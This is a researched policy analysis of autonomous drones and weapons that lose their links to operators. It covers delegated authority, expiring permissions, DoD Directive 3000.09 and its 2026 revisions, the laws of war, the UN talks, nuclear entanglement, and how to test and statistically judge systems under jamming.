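A slow link can sometimes spare the commander this choice. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that a person can stay in charge of authorising targets without steering the weapon. Even a slow link can carry a detection report with a small image in a few seconds, and the reply takes far less time. The commander therefore has to choose between giving up and delegating only if the enemy cuts the slow link too.

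### What a missing operator can't correct

Nobody can recall a weapon that has lost its link, or update it if a ceasefire begins, friendly troops enter the area, or the operator realises that the target was a mistake. The weapon has only the information it held when the link failed and whatever its own sensors detect.

Mistakes can also repeat. Suppose 100 drones carry the same model, and it mistakes a common farm vehicle for a rocket launcher. With working links, an operator may notice the first error and stop the other drones. If the links are down, every drone that finds such a vehicle may attack it.

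Models do fail this way when conditions change. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Maven's vision models were trained mainly on Middle Eastern imagery and were of little use when the United States tried to monitor refugee movements in Ukraine with them after the 2022 invasion. The developers had to add satellite images of Ukraine to the training data, and they had time to do so because the system was helping analysts and wasn't firing weapons.

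Human supervision can fail even when the link works. The same paper describes two incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq in which American Patriot air-defence units shot down friendly aircraft. In the first, the operator had less than ten seconds to react. The Army then kept launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. In the second, an officer ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare, and the system fired automatically.

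These cases suggest that losing an overloaded supervisor reduces safety less than it seems to. Supervisors may still help in slower missions. For example, a person watching a parked vehicle through a drone's camera may have minutes to notice a mistake.

### Limits set before launch

A commander can choose a middle course between constant supervision and full freedom by limiting what the machine may do alone. For example, a drone might have permission to attack one armoured vehicle within a 5 km by 5 km area between 14:00 and 14:30. The commander has then approved a type of target at a particular place and time without seeing the individual vehicle.

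Each limit relies on something an enemy can attack. To stay within an area, the drone has to know its position. If spoofing makes it place every vehicle 500 metres too far east, the area in which it will actually attack shifts 500 metres west and could include a village just outside the intended western edge.

Ordinary navigation errors are easier to handle than spoofing, because the software can keep a margin inside the boundary. If the uncertainty is 30 metres and the margin is three times that, 93% of the 5-kilometre square stays usable. With the 500-metre uncertainty of magnetic navigation, the margin is 1.5 kilometres, which leaves a 2-kilometre square, or 16% of the area. The machine should therefore have less authority when its navigation is worse. A margin offers little protection against spoofing, since the software may treat a false position as accurate.

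A time limit is more robust, because even a cheap quartz clock drifts by only a small fraction of a second in half an hour. But the drone should count the time since launch on its own clock, so that a spoofer can't extend its permission by setting the clock back.

Limits on target type are only as reliable as the on-board model that identifies the targets. They work best for objects that look unlike anything civilian, such as a large air-defence radar. "Military truck" is a much riskier category because civilian trucks can look similar. A cap on the number of attacks doesn't prevent the first mistake, but it limits how many times one machine can repeat it.

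### Authority that expires

A force can design a weapon to continue until it receives an order to stop, or to stop unless it receives permission to continue. Jamming blocks both messages, so the first weapon keeps attacking and the second stops. A compromise is to give the weapon permission that expires after a fixed time unless the operator renews it.

longest time it can fight without contact = longest time nobody can recall it = length of the permission

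If a weapon's permission lasts 20 minutes, an enemy has to block the link for up to 20 minutes to disable it, and during that time the weapon's own side may be unable to call it off. A commander who extends the permission to make jamming less effective also extends the time the weapon may be impossible to recall.

Renewals can be very short messages, so they often get through a poor link. If the operator sends one every minute and 80% are lost at random, the chance of losing 20 in a row is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Continuous jamming would block them all, but the enemy would have to keep transmitting, which makes the jammer easier to find. Like model updates, renewals need digital signatures and protection against replay.

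How long permission to attack should last depends on what might change. With the earlier requirement of 90% confidence, permission to attack a command post should last only about a minute if the post has a 5% chance of moving each minute, but could last about 11 minutes if that chance were 0.5%. A bridge doesn't move, but a bus can drive onto it in seconds, so the time limit also has to reflect how quickly civilians could arrive.

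When the permission runs out or a check fails, the machine should abort by default, because this ends the attack without requiring a message from anyone. A reusable drone can lock its weapon and leave. A one-way attack drone may have no safe way to land, so it needs an empty place to crash or a reliable way to disarm its warhead. Aborting wastes weapons and lets some real targets escape, and an enemy may learn to trigger it with decoys or false signals.

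### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The 2012 version of the US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons had a separate rule for lost communications. If communications failed or deteriorated, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform was allowed to engage only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The January 2023 version has no separate rule for lost communications.

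Dropping that sentence had a limited effect because the US Department of Defense still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A drone that can choose its own targets when the link fails therefore counts as an autonomous weapon, even if an operator controls it the rest of the time. With some exceptions, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must also approve it before it enters service. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need.

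The directive also has a more general rule that affects weapons that lose their link. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. Without a link it can't get that input, so it must end the attack. But a weapon that is still within its time and area may continue without contact, and the directive sets no maximum for either.

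The directive is stricter about target types. An operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks as a target group, but cannot select all tanks of a particular model. The drone with permission to attack any armoured vehicle in its square would therefore be an autonomous weapon and would normally need senior approval.

The rules are less clear for operator-supervised weapons. Some of them, including those that defend uncrewed vehicles against enemy equipment, are exempt from the senior review. These weapons must be designed to let an operator step in and end an engagement, but the directive doesn't specify whether the exemption still applies when jamming makes that impossible.

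The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can include a decision made before launch. The Pentagon described it more strictly in a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying it maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised both versions of the directive for not defining "appropriate" or specifying who decides what it means.

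### Revisions in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September. No updated text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to the rules.

Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, describes the memorandum as ordering a sweeping revision of Biden-era limits. The memorandum gives no specific instruction about lost links. It requires AI systems to be controllable, so that someone can monitor them and take corrective action, and it requires the government to ensure that no adversary can disable or degrade the systems American forces depend on. These requirements conflict when a link fails. A weapon that stops when jammed meets the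 first requirement but lets an adversary disable it, whereas one that continues resists the jamming but can no longer be monitored or corrected.

A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a hasty update. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

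*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft Senate defence bill that would require human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, and a fail-safe that enables manual control. Authority that expires might count as a way to terminate, but it wouldn't restore manual control over a jammed link. The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang was uncertain whether the Senate version would become law.

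The Pentagon is moving quickly to use more autonomous machines. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new command for them should be ready for its first operations by 1 October 2027.

### The legal duties to verify and cancel

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires users of autonomous weapons to follow the law of war and requires a legal review of each weapon.

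These legal duties belong to people, so a commander can't hand them to software. The difficulty is deciding what is feasible once the link is lost. The law permits artillery even though a crew can't recall a shell. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two at a place the crew chose, while a loitering munition might search for hours. The longer it searches and the larger the area, the less the commander can know at launch about what it will hit.

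A commander who expects jamming has to take more precautions in advance, such as limiting the drone to a smaller area or authorising it for a shorter time. If the drone's software can recognise signs that an attack should stop, such as a crowd or an ambulance, turning that function on is arguably one of the feasible precautions. Judging whether harm would be excessive is harder for a machine, because it depends on the military value of the target. The value of destroying a bridge, for example, depends on whether enemy troops still need to cross it, and a drone without a link may have no access to that information.

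### The UN talks

No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions require consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. The states gave their expert group until 2026 to work out the elements of a possible instrument.

In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to that group, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. Australia was not among them. NATO's principles instead refer to appropriate levels of judgment and care. The United States has repeatedly objected to the word "control", according to Human Rights Watch, and in 2021 proposed a voluntary code of conduct that won little support.

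The disagreement over wording matters when a weapon loses its link to its operator. A strict reading of "meaningful human control" might rule out any attack that nobody can stop, while a looser one might accept limits on area, time and target type as a form of control. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended limits of this kind in 2021, along with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch also wants that ban, but the American directive allows such weapons after senior review.

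### How much authority to delegate

Daniels argues in the Atlantic Council report that the technology is advancing faster than the rules on authority, as well as testing and training, and that adversaries will exploit the gap. Daniels wants the Pentagon to clarify who holds authority over an AI system throughout its life. For a drone that may lose contact, that would mean knowing who sets its limits, who can extend them and who answers for what it does after losing contact. The report also wants troops to use AI with "earned confidence rather than reflexive doubt". The AI firms that sponsored the report would benefit from that confidence, but the recommendation on authority would be useful even to a force that delegated very little.

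Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that lost communications are the strongest military reason for autonomy. It argues that autonomy is also most dangerous under those conditions, because the model is more likely to fail and nobody can step in. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that have to react instantly would be exempt.

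Five seconds is a weak safeguard by the group's own evidence, since the Patriot operator had nearly ten and still couldn't exercise real control. The figure, which the group calls a bare minimum, rests partly on a laboratory study of how quickly drivers of automated cars understand the traffic around them, which may be easier than identifying a target. The rule also wouldn't help when the link is broken, because the request would never reach the operator. In jammed areas it would work as a ban with waivers, so the conditions for granting a waiver would matter much more than the number of seconds.

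Companies that make autonomous systems disagree about how much autonomy weapons should have. Brandon Tseng, who co-founded Shield AI, told TechCrunch in 2024 that nobody wanted AI to make the final decision to kill. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, has argued that there is no moral high ground in using a landmine that can't tell a school bus from a tank. His point about mines, which Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover, is fair, but a smarter weapon can also search a much larger area. Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon was partly about autonomy, since the company refused to remove safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons, according to Liang.

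The evidence supports letting a cut-off machine navigate and make the final approach to a target that an operator approved moments earlier. The case for letting it choose its own targets is much weaker, except where the targets are distinctive military equipment, few civilians are nearby and the permission lasts only a short time. An air-defence radar at sea might meet those conditions, but trucks on a road near a town would not.

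### When the same satellites serve nuclear forces

An attack meant to cut drones off from their operators can also affect nuclear forces, because drones and nuclear forces sometimes use the same satellites. Early-warning satellites, which detect the heat of missile launches, support conventional missile defence as well as nuclear warning. Some American communications satellites carry both nuclear orders and ordinary military traffic. GPS satellites also carry sensors that detect nuclear explosions. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment argued in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that attacks on such shared systems could turn a conventional war into a nuclear one without either side intending it.

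Suppose China disables an American early-warning satellite to weaken missile defences in the Pacific. American leaders can't tell whether China wants to help conventional missiles get through or to hide a nuclear launch. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between continents. Satellites can detect it within the first minute or two, but ground radars may not detect it until roughly halfway, so losing the satellites could halve the warning time. If the United States responded by putting its nuclear forces on higher alert, China might think it was preparing to strike.

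Jamming creates a similar problem. One burst of GPS interference over Europe came from Cosmos 2546, a Russian early-warning satellite. A country that attacked the satellite to protect its own navigation would also damage Russia's ability to detect a nuclear attack.

Machines that nobody can recall could make a crisis harder to stop. If two governments agreed to halt attacks near nuclear bases, a drone without a link would not receive the order and could keep attacking until its permission expired. Commanders can exclude known nuclear sites before launch, but states hide some nuclear sites and use others for conventional forces too.

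The Senate's draft bill would forbid using AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, though not in nuclear targeting. The ban wouldn't help a president who has to decide after the warning satellites have stopped transmitting. Separate satellites for nuclear and conventional forces would reduce the danger, but they would take years to build. An agreement not to interfere with warning satellites would be cheaper, but it would also protect a warning satellite that can jam GPS.

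## Testing whether a system works when cut off

A commander who lets a drone fight for 20 minutes without contact is relying on earlier tests of how it behaves with no link and no satellite navigation. Ordinary tests are a poor guide to this because the links are usually good, engineers switch off one service at a time, and nobody on the range is trying to make the drone fail.

### Failures that come together

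Suppose a drone uses satellite navigation to fly home when it loses its control link, and its pilot steers by landmarks when it loses satellite navigation. The drone will pass a test of either failure alone, but those tests don't show what it does when a single truck jams both and leaves it with no pilot and no position fix.

Treating the two failures as independent also makes it look very rare for both to happen on the same flight. If each happens on 2% of flights, both would happen by chance on one flight in 2,500. But if an enemy always jams them together, both happen on one flight in 50, and the enemy will presumably pick the flights that matter most. When the drone loses its link, it also loses access to any model that runs remotely.

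### Designing the test

A sound test starts with a list of everything the system needs from outside, including easily forgotten services such as map and login servers. A Starlink outage that left two dozen Navy boats adrift revealed by accident that they all depended on Starlink.

Testers then remove each service alone, then several together. Six services, each on or off, give 2⁶, or 64, combinations, and testing each combination 30 times would take 1,920 flights. Testing only normal conditions, each single failure, each pair of failures and the loss of all six reduces this to 23 combinations, or 690 flights. If that is still too many, testers can start with the pairs that a single attack would remove, such as satellite navigation and the control link.

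A service can also deteriorate without disappearing. The table gives invented results for two drones as their links get worse.

| Messages lost | Missions drone A completes | Missions drone B completes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 98% |
| 20% | 88% | 97% |
| 40% | 84% | 95% |
| 60% | 77% | 30% |
| 80% | 65% | 2% |

A test that stopped at 40% would make drone B look better. Plotting the whole range shows that A's performance declines gradually, while B's collapses somewhere between 40% and 60%. AgentComm-Bench has 11 levels of severity, so its results can be plotted this way.

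Testers should also measure the jamming at the drone. A ridge or a badly aimed antenna can leave the drone with almost no interference, and the flight would then count as a success against a jammer that barely affected it.

Systems need separate tests for false data, because a drone that switches correctly to its camera when it loses its satellite fix may still accept a spoofed fix. Testers can also add decoys, old reports with new timestamps, and false messages from a captured unit.

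The test should continue after the service comes back, to find out how long the system takes to rebuild an accurate picture of the situation and whether it repeats finished tasks or acts on expired orders. The outage also has to last long enough to expose delayed failures, such as a login that expires after twelve hours.

A force needs to test a system against both scripted attacks and a human opponent who watches how the system reacts and changes tactics. Scripted attacks are easier to repeat, so they are better for comparing systems, while a human opponent can find weaknesses that the script doesn't cover. For example, if a drone always climbs when it loses its link, a person will notice and wait for it at the higher altitude.

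### Counting wrong actions

Suppose two attack drones each complete 70 of 100 missions under jamming. The first aborts the other 30, while the second aborts 20 and attacks the wrong vehicle in 10. Their success rates are the same, but the second is far more dangerous to civilians and friendly troops.

Testers therefore have to separate safe aborts from wrong actions. Wrong actions include attacking the wrong object, leaving the permitted area, continuing after permission has expired, and reporting a false position with high confidence. Testers should also record how long the system or its operator takes to notice a fault. The range has to contain things that the drone should leave alone, such as civilian trucks, to test whether it attacks them.

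### What 30 perfect flights prove

If a drone fails on a share *p* of its flights, and the flights are independent, the chance of 30 flights without a failure is (1 − *p*)³⁰. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate compatible with a perfect record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

Thirty perfect flights therefore still allow a true failure rate of about 10%. The same formula gives the limit for other numbers of flights.

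| Flights without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single failure in 30 flights raises the limit to about 15%.

These limits apply only to the conditions of the test. If the 30 flights cover six kinds of jamming, with five flights each, a perfect record against any one kind is still consistent with a failure rate as high as 45%. The formula also overstates the evidence from 30 flights on one dry afternoon, because a fault that appears only in rain could not have occurred.

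Rare wrong actions take the most test flights to detect. If 299 flights produced no wrong attacks, the result would still be compatible with a rate of 1%. At that rate, an army that launched 10,000 such drones, about as many Hornets as Ukraine reportedly used in three months, would make 100 wrong attacks. Running the targeting model on thousands of recorded images is a cheaper way to look for such errors, although images from the same few flights aren't independent tests.

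### The Alaska trial

In June 2025, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit tested cheap long-range attack drones under jamming near Fairbanks, Alaska. *Jammed and confused* (Albon, 2025) reports the results for two American models. AV's Red Dragon repeatedly failed to find its target when jammed and crashed into a hill. Dragoon's Sender flew past its target, crashed and caught fire. Both got closer to their targets by the end of the four-day test, but neither performed well under jamming.

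Trent Emeneker, a DIU project leader, said it was too early to diagnose the Alaska failures, because jamming and software bugs can interact. Albon's *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (2025) attributes them partly to jamming and partly to immature technology. Five companies had brought drones or radios, and most were flying their systems outside a laboratory for the first time. In the SPRIN-D challenge, six of the nine teams couldn't fly 100 metres even though no enemy was attacking their sensors, so some of the Alaska failures might have happened without jamming.

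The soldiers' jamming equipment was often ineffective too, according to SAN's *Pentagon overhauls drone policy after Alaska test failures*, so a capable enemy might have caused more failures. Flying the same routes with and without jamming would help show which failures jamming caused, but no such comparison appears to be public. The trial is good evidence that these two prototypes weren't ready in mid-2025, but it is far too small to estimate a failure rate for American drones in general.

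### Army exercises under jamming

At the National Training Center in California, a full-time opposing force jams the radios of visiting brigades. Its officers say in Breaking Defense's *‘California jammin’* (2026) that they can't cut off all of a brigade's communications. Visiting units usually find a backup that works, but it may be a crackling voice radio or slow text chat instead of a live digital map. Decisions then take longer, and parts of the brigade move without coordinating, so the opposing force can defeat them one at a time. A test that recorded only whether messages arrived would miss most of this harm. One of the officers has fought eight to ten of these battles a year for seven years, but they give no figures for the delay.

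The opposing force also finds attacks that a script might leave out. It tunes in to the video from visitors' drones, reads the operators' coordinates off the picture, and launches a simulated strike on the operators. It has also used AI to imitate visiting commanders' voices and give false orders.

Other exercises have also used opponents who were free to choose their own tactics. Defense One (2026) describes a mock assault at Eglin Air Force Base in which American special operators attacked counter-drone troops with a wide range of drones, many of them resistant to jamming. The general in charge of the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said the exercise had helped to set priorities. In Lithuania, American cavalry and British paratroopers fought an unscripted mock battle under electronic warfare, according to DVIDS's *2d Cavalry Regiment Advances Counter-UAS Integration during Flytrap 5.0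 in Lithuania*.

### The Drone Dominance trials

The Pentagon's $1.1 billion Drone Dominance Program ranks makers of cheap attack drones in competitions called Gauntlets and orders the most from the highest scorers. The first Gauntlet, held at Fort Benning, Georgia, in early 2026, included about 800 flights. Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions* reports that the distance runs had no jamming. Pine trees did interfere with radio signals, according to Zoldi's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*. A fibre-optic drone won with a score of 99.3.

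The plan for the second Gauntlet was much closer to wartime conditions. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II* describes unscripted missions against fixed and moving targets, with continuous attacks on both control links and satellite navigation. Soldiers would fly the drones instead of company pilots. Makers of fibre-optic drones also had to provide a second means of control, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II*. The Ukrainian company Phantom Defense built the counter-drone environment, according to Mukhina (2026) in *Ukrainian producer that neutralized more than 7,000 drones over 100 square kilometers*.

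*Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) quotes DIU's results from Fort Carson, Colorado. Operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 types of drone, and each of the 11 types in the long-range contest reached 15 kilometres. In the first Gauntlet, only 24% of drones reached 10 kilometres.

The drones have probably improved, but these two figures don't measure by how much. The first seems to count individual drones and the second counts types, so a type that reached 15 kilometres only once might still be counted. A qualifying round had also removed weaker designs. Even a drone that flies 15 kilometres may miss its target.

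The published results appear to include no failure rate under jamming and no count of wrong attacks. There were 81 sorties per type on average. Even if all 81 had succeeded under identical jamming, the true failure rate could be nearly 4%, and the flights covered different missions and conditions.

The winners' statements give no rates either. Perennial Autonomy, which won the long-range contest, says its drones proved reliable under "heavily contested conditions" (Terrill, 2026, *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition*). Neros, which won the close-quarters contest, emphasises its drone's terminal guidance. The Pentagon presumably has more detailed data, since it ordered 8,000 drones from Perennial and 14,000 from Neros. Publishing each type's hit rate with and without jamming would settle many arguments, but it would also help an enemy decide what to jam.

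### Why live jamming is difficult at home

Jamming on a test range can affect aircraft far outside it. An official warning for one GPS test at China Lake, a US Navy site in California, covered aircraft nearly 550 miles (885 kilometres) away, according to ExecutiveGov. A transmitter on the ground can reach an airliner only within about 450 kilometres, so the warning probably included a wide margin or allowed for a transmitter in the air. The tests can still be dangerous. AVweb's *GPS Jamming Tests Frustrate Pilots, Controllers* mentions a business jet that took a wrong turn into the restricted airspace of White Sands Missile Range.

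Only two American sites, White Sands in New Mexico and the Nevada Test and Training Range, regularly host jamming of GPS and mobile phone signals, according to a military manual cited in Defense One's *Special operators seek larger ranges for electronic warfare and drone development* (2025). Elsewhere, the Federal Aviation Administration has to give permission and warn pilots, and it had issued only ten such warnings in 2025 by early December. Instructors on an Army robotics course at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, had to look as far away as Alabama for a place to practise under jamming, and even there they couldn't use GPS jammers.

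Private companies face another obstacle, because American law bans deliberately interfering with authorised radio signals. The FCC's *Application of Section 333 of the Communications Act* (July 2026) clarified that a company with an experimental licence may jam the control link of its own drone, if the work is for government use and disturbs nobody else. The ruling doesn't cover jamming satellite navigation, so a company can't rely on it to test a drone that loses both at once. The same company must also operate the jammer and the drone, so an independent opponent can't do the jamming. A companion ruling sets out when companies working for the federal government, or under its oversight, are covered by the government's exemption from the ban.

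### What simulation misses

Engineers can also imitate the effects of jamming without transmitting anything. At the Ivy Mass exercise in Colorado in April and May 2026, an Army team fitted small devices into the communications cables of the 4th Infantry Division's vehicles. The devices disrupted the division's traffic as jamming would, without affecting civilian networks (Feeney, 2026, *Emulating the invisible threat*). Soldiers had to work out whether they faced a broken cable, a faulty radio or an attack, then switch to a backup.

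Reports about overcoming interference rose from two or three in a typical exercise to hundreds, partly because of how many outages the team created. Feeney works for the centre that ran the tests.

A device like this can repeat the same outage exactly, which helps when comparing software. But because it sits in the cable, it can't test how well the antenna and receiver reject a jammer. Soldiers also can't locate the jammer by its signal or move behind a hill to escape it. So far, the device imitates only the loss of low-orbit satellite links and mobile networks.

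Fully simulated battles leave out more, because they simplify jamming and sensor errors and limit the enemy to the tactics a programmer gave it. Simulation is most useful for trying the many combinations that live flights can't cover and choosing which ones to fly. If the live results differ widely from the predictions, the simulated results for the combinations that weren't flown are doubtful too.

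### The 99% claim

Brandon Tseng, Shield AI's president, said in May 2026 that "the vast majority, if not 99% of our military systems, fail" when an enemy jams GPS and communications (Taylor, 2026, *Shield AI president*). He added that AI pilots solve the problem. Shield AI sells one, so Tseng has a commercial interest in the claim. He cited no count of systems or tests, and the 99% may be a figure of speech. The article's headline applies the claim to autonomous systems, a narrower group than the military systems Tseng mentioned.

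The weaker claim that many systems fail under heavy jamming is plausible and fits the Alaska trial. Fibre-optic drones are an exception. If the second Gauntlet went as planned, its 11 long-range drone types also flew at least 15 kilometres under jamming.

To test the claim, testers would need to draw a random sample of types from a list of systems in service, and agree beforehand on the jamming and on what counts as failure. Each system would then attempt the same mission with the jammers on and off. If 99% of types failed, a sample of 20 would contain two or more working types less than 2% of the time, so two successes would be strong evidence against the claim. If all 20 failed, the true failure rate could still be as low as 86%. Showing that at least 99% fail would take about 300 types with no successes. Counting machines instead of types could also change the answer, because one common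 drone may outnumber dozens of rare ones.

Tseng suggested asking rival companies to show their past ten missions in Ukraine. Ten successes would still be consistent with a failure rate of 26%, and if a company picked the missions because they succeeded, they couldn't be used to estimate how often it fails. A complete log of launches under jamming, including the failures, would be much better evidence, and Shield AI could start by publishing its own.
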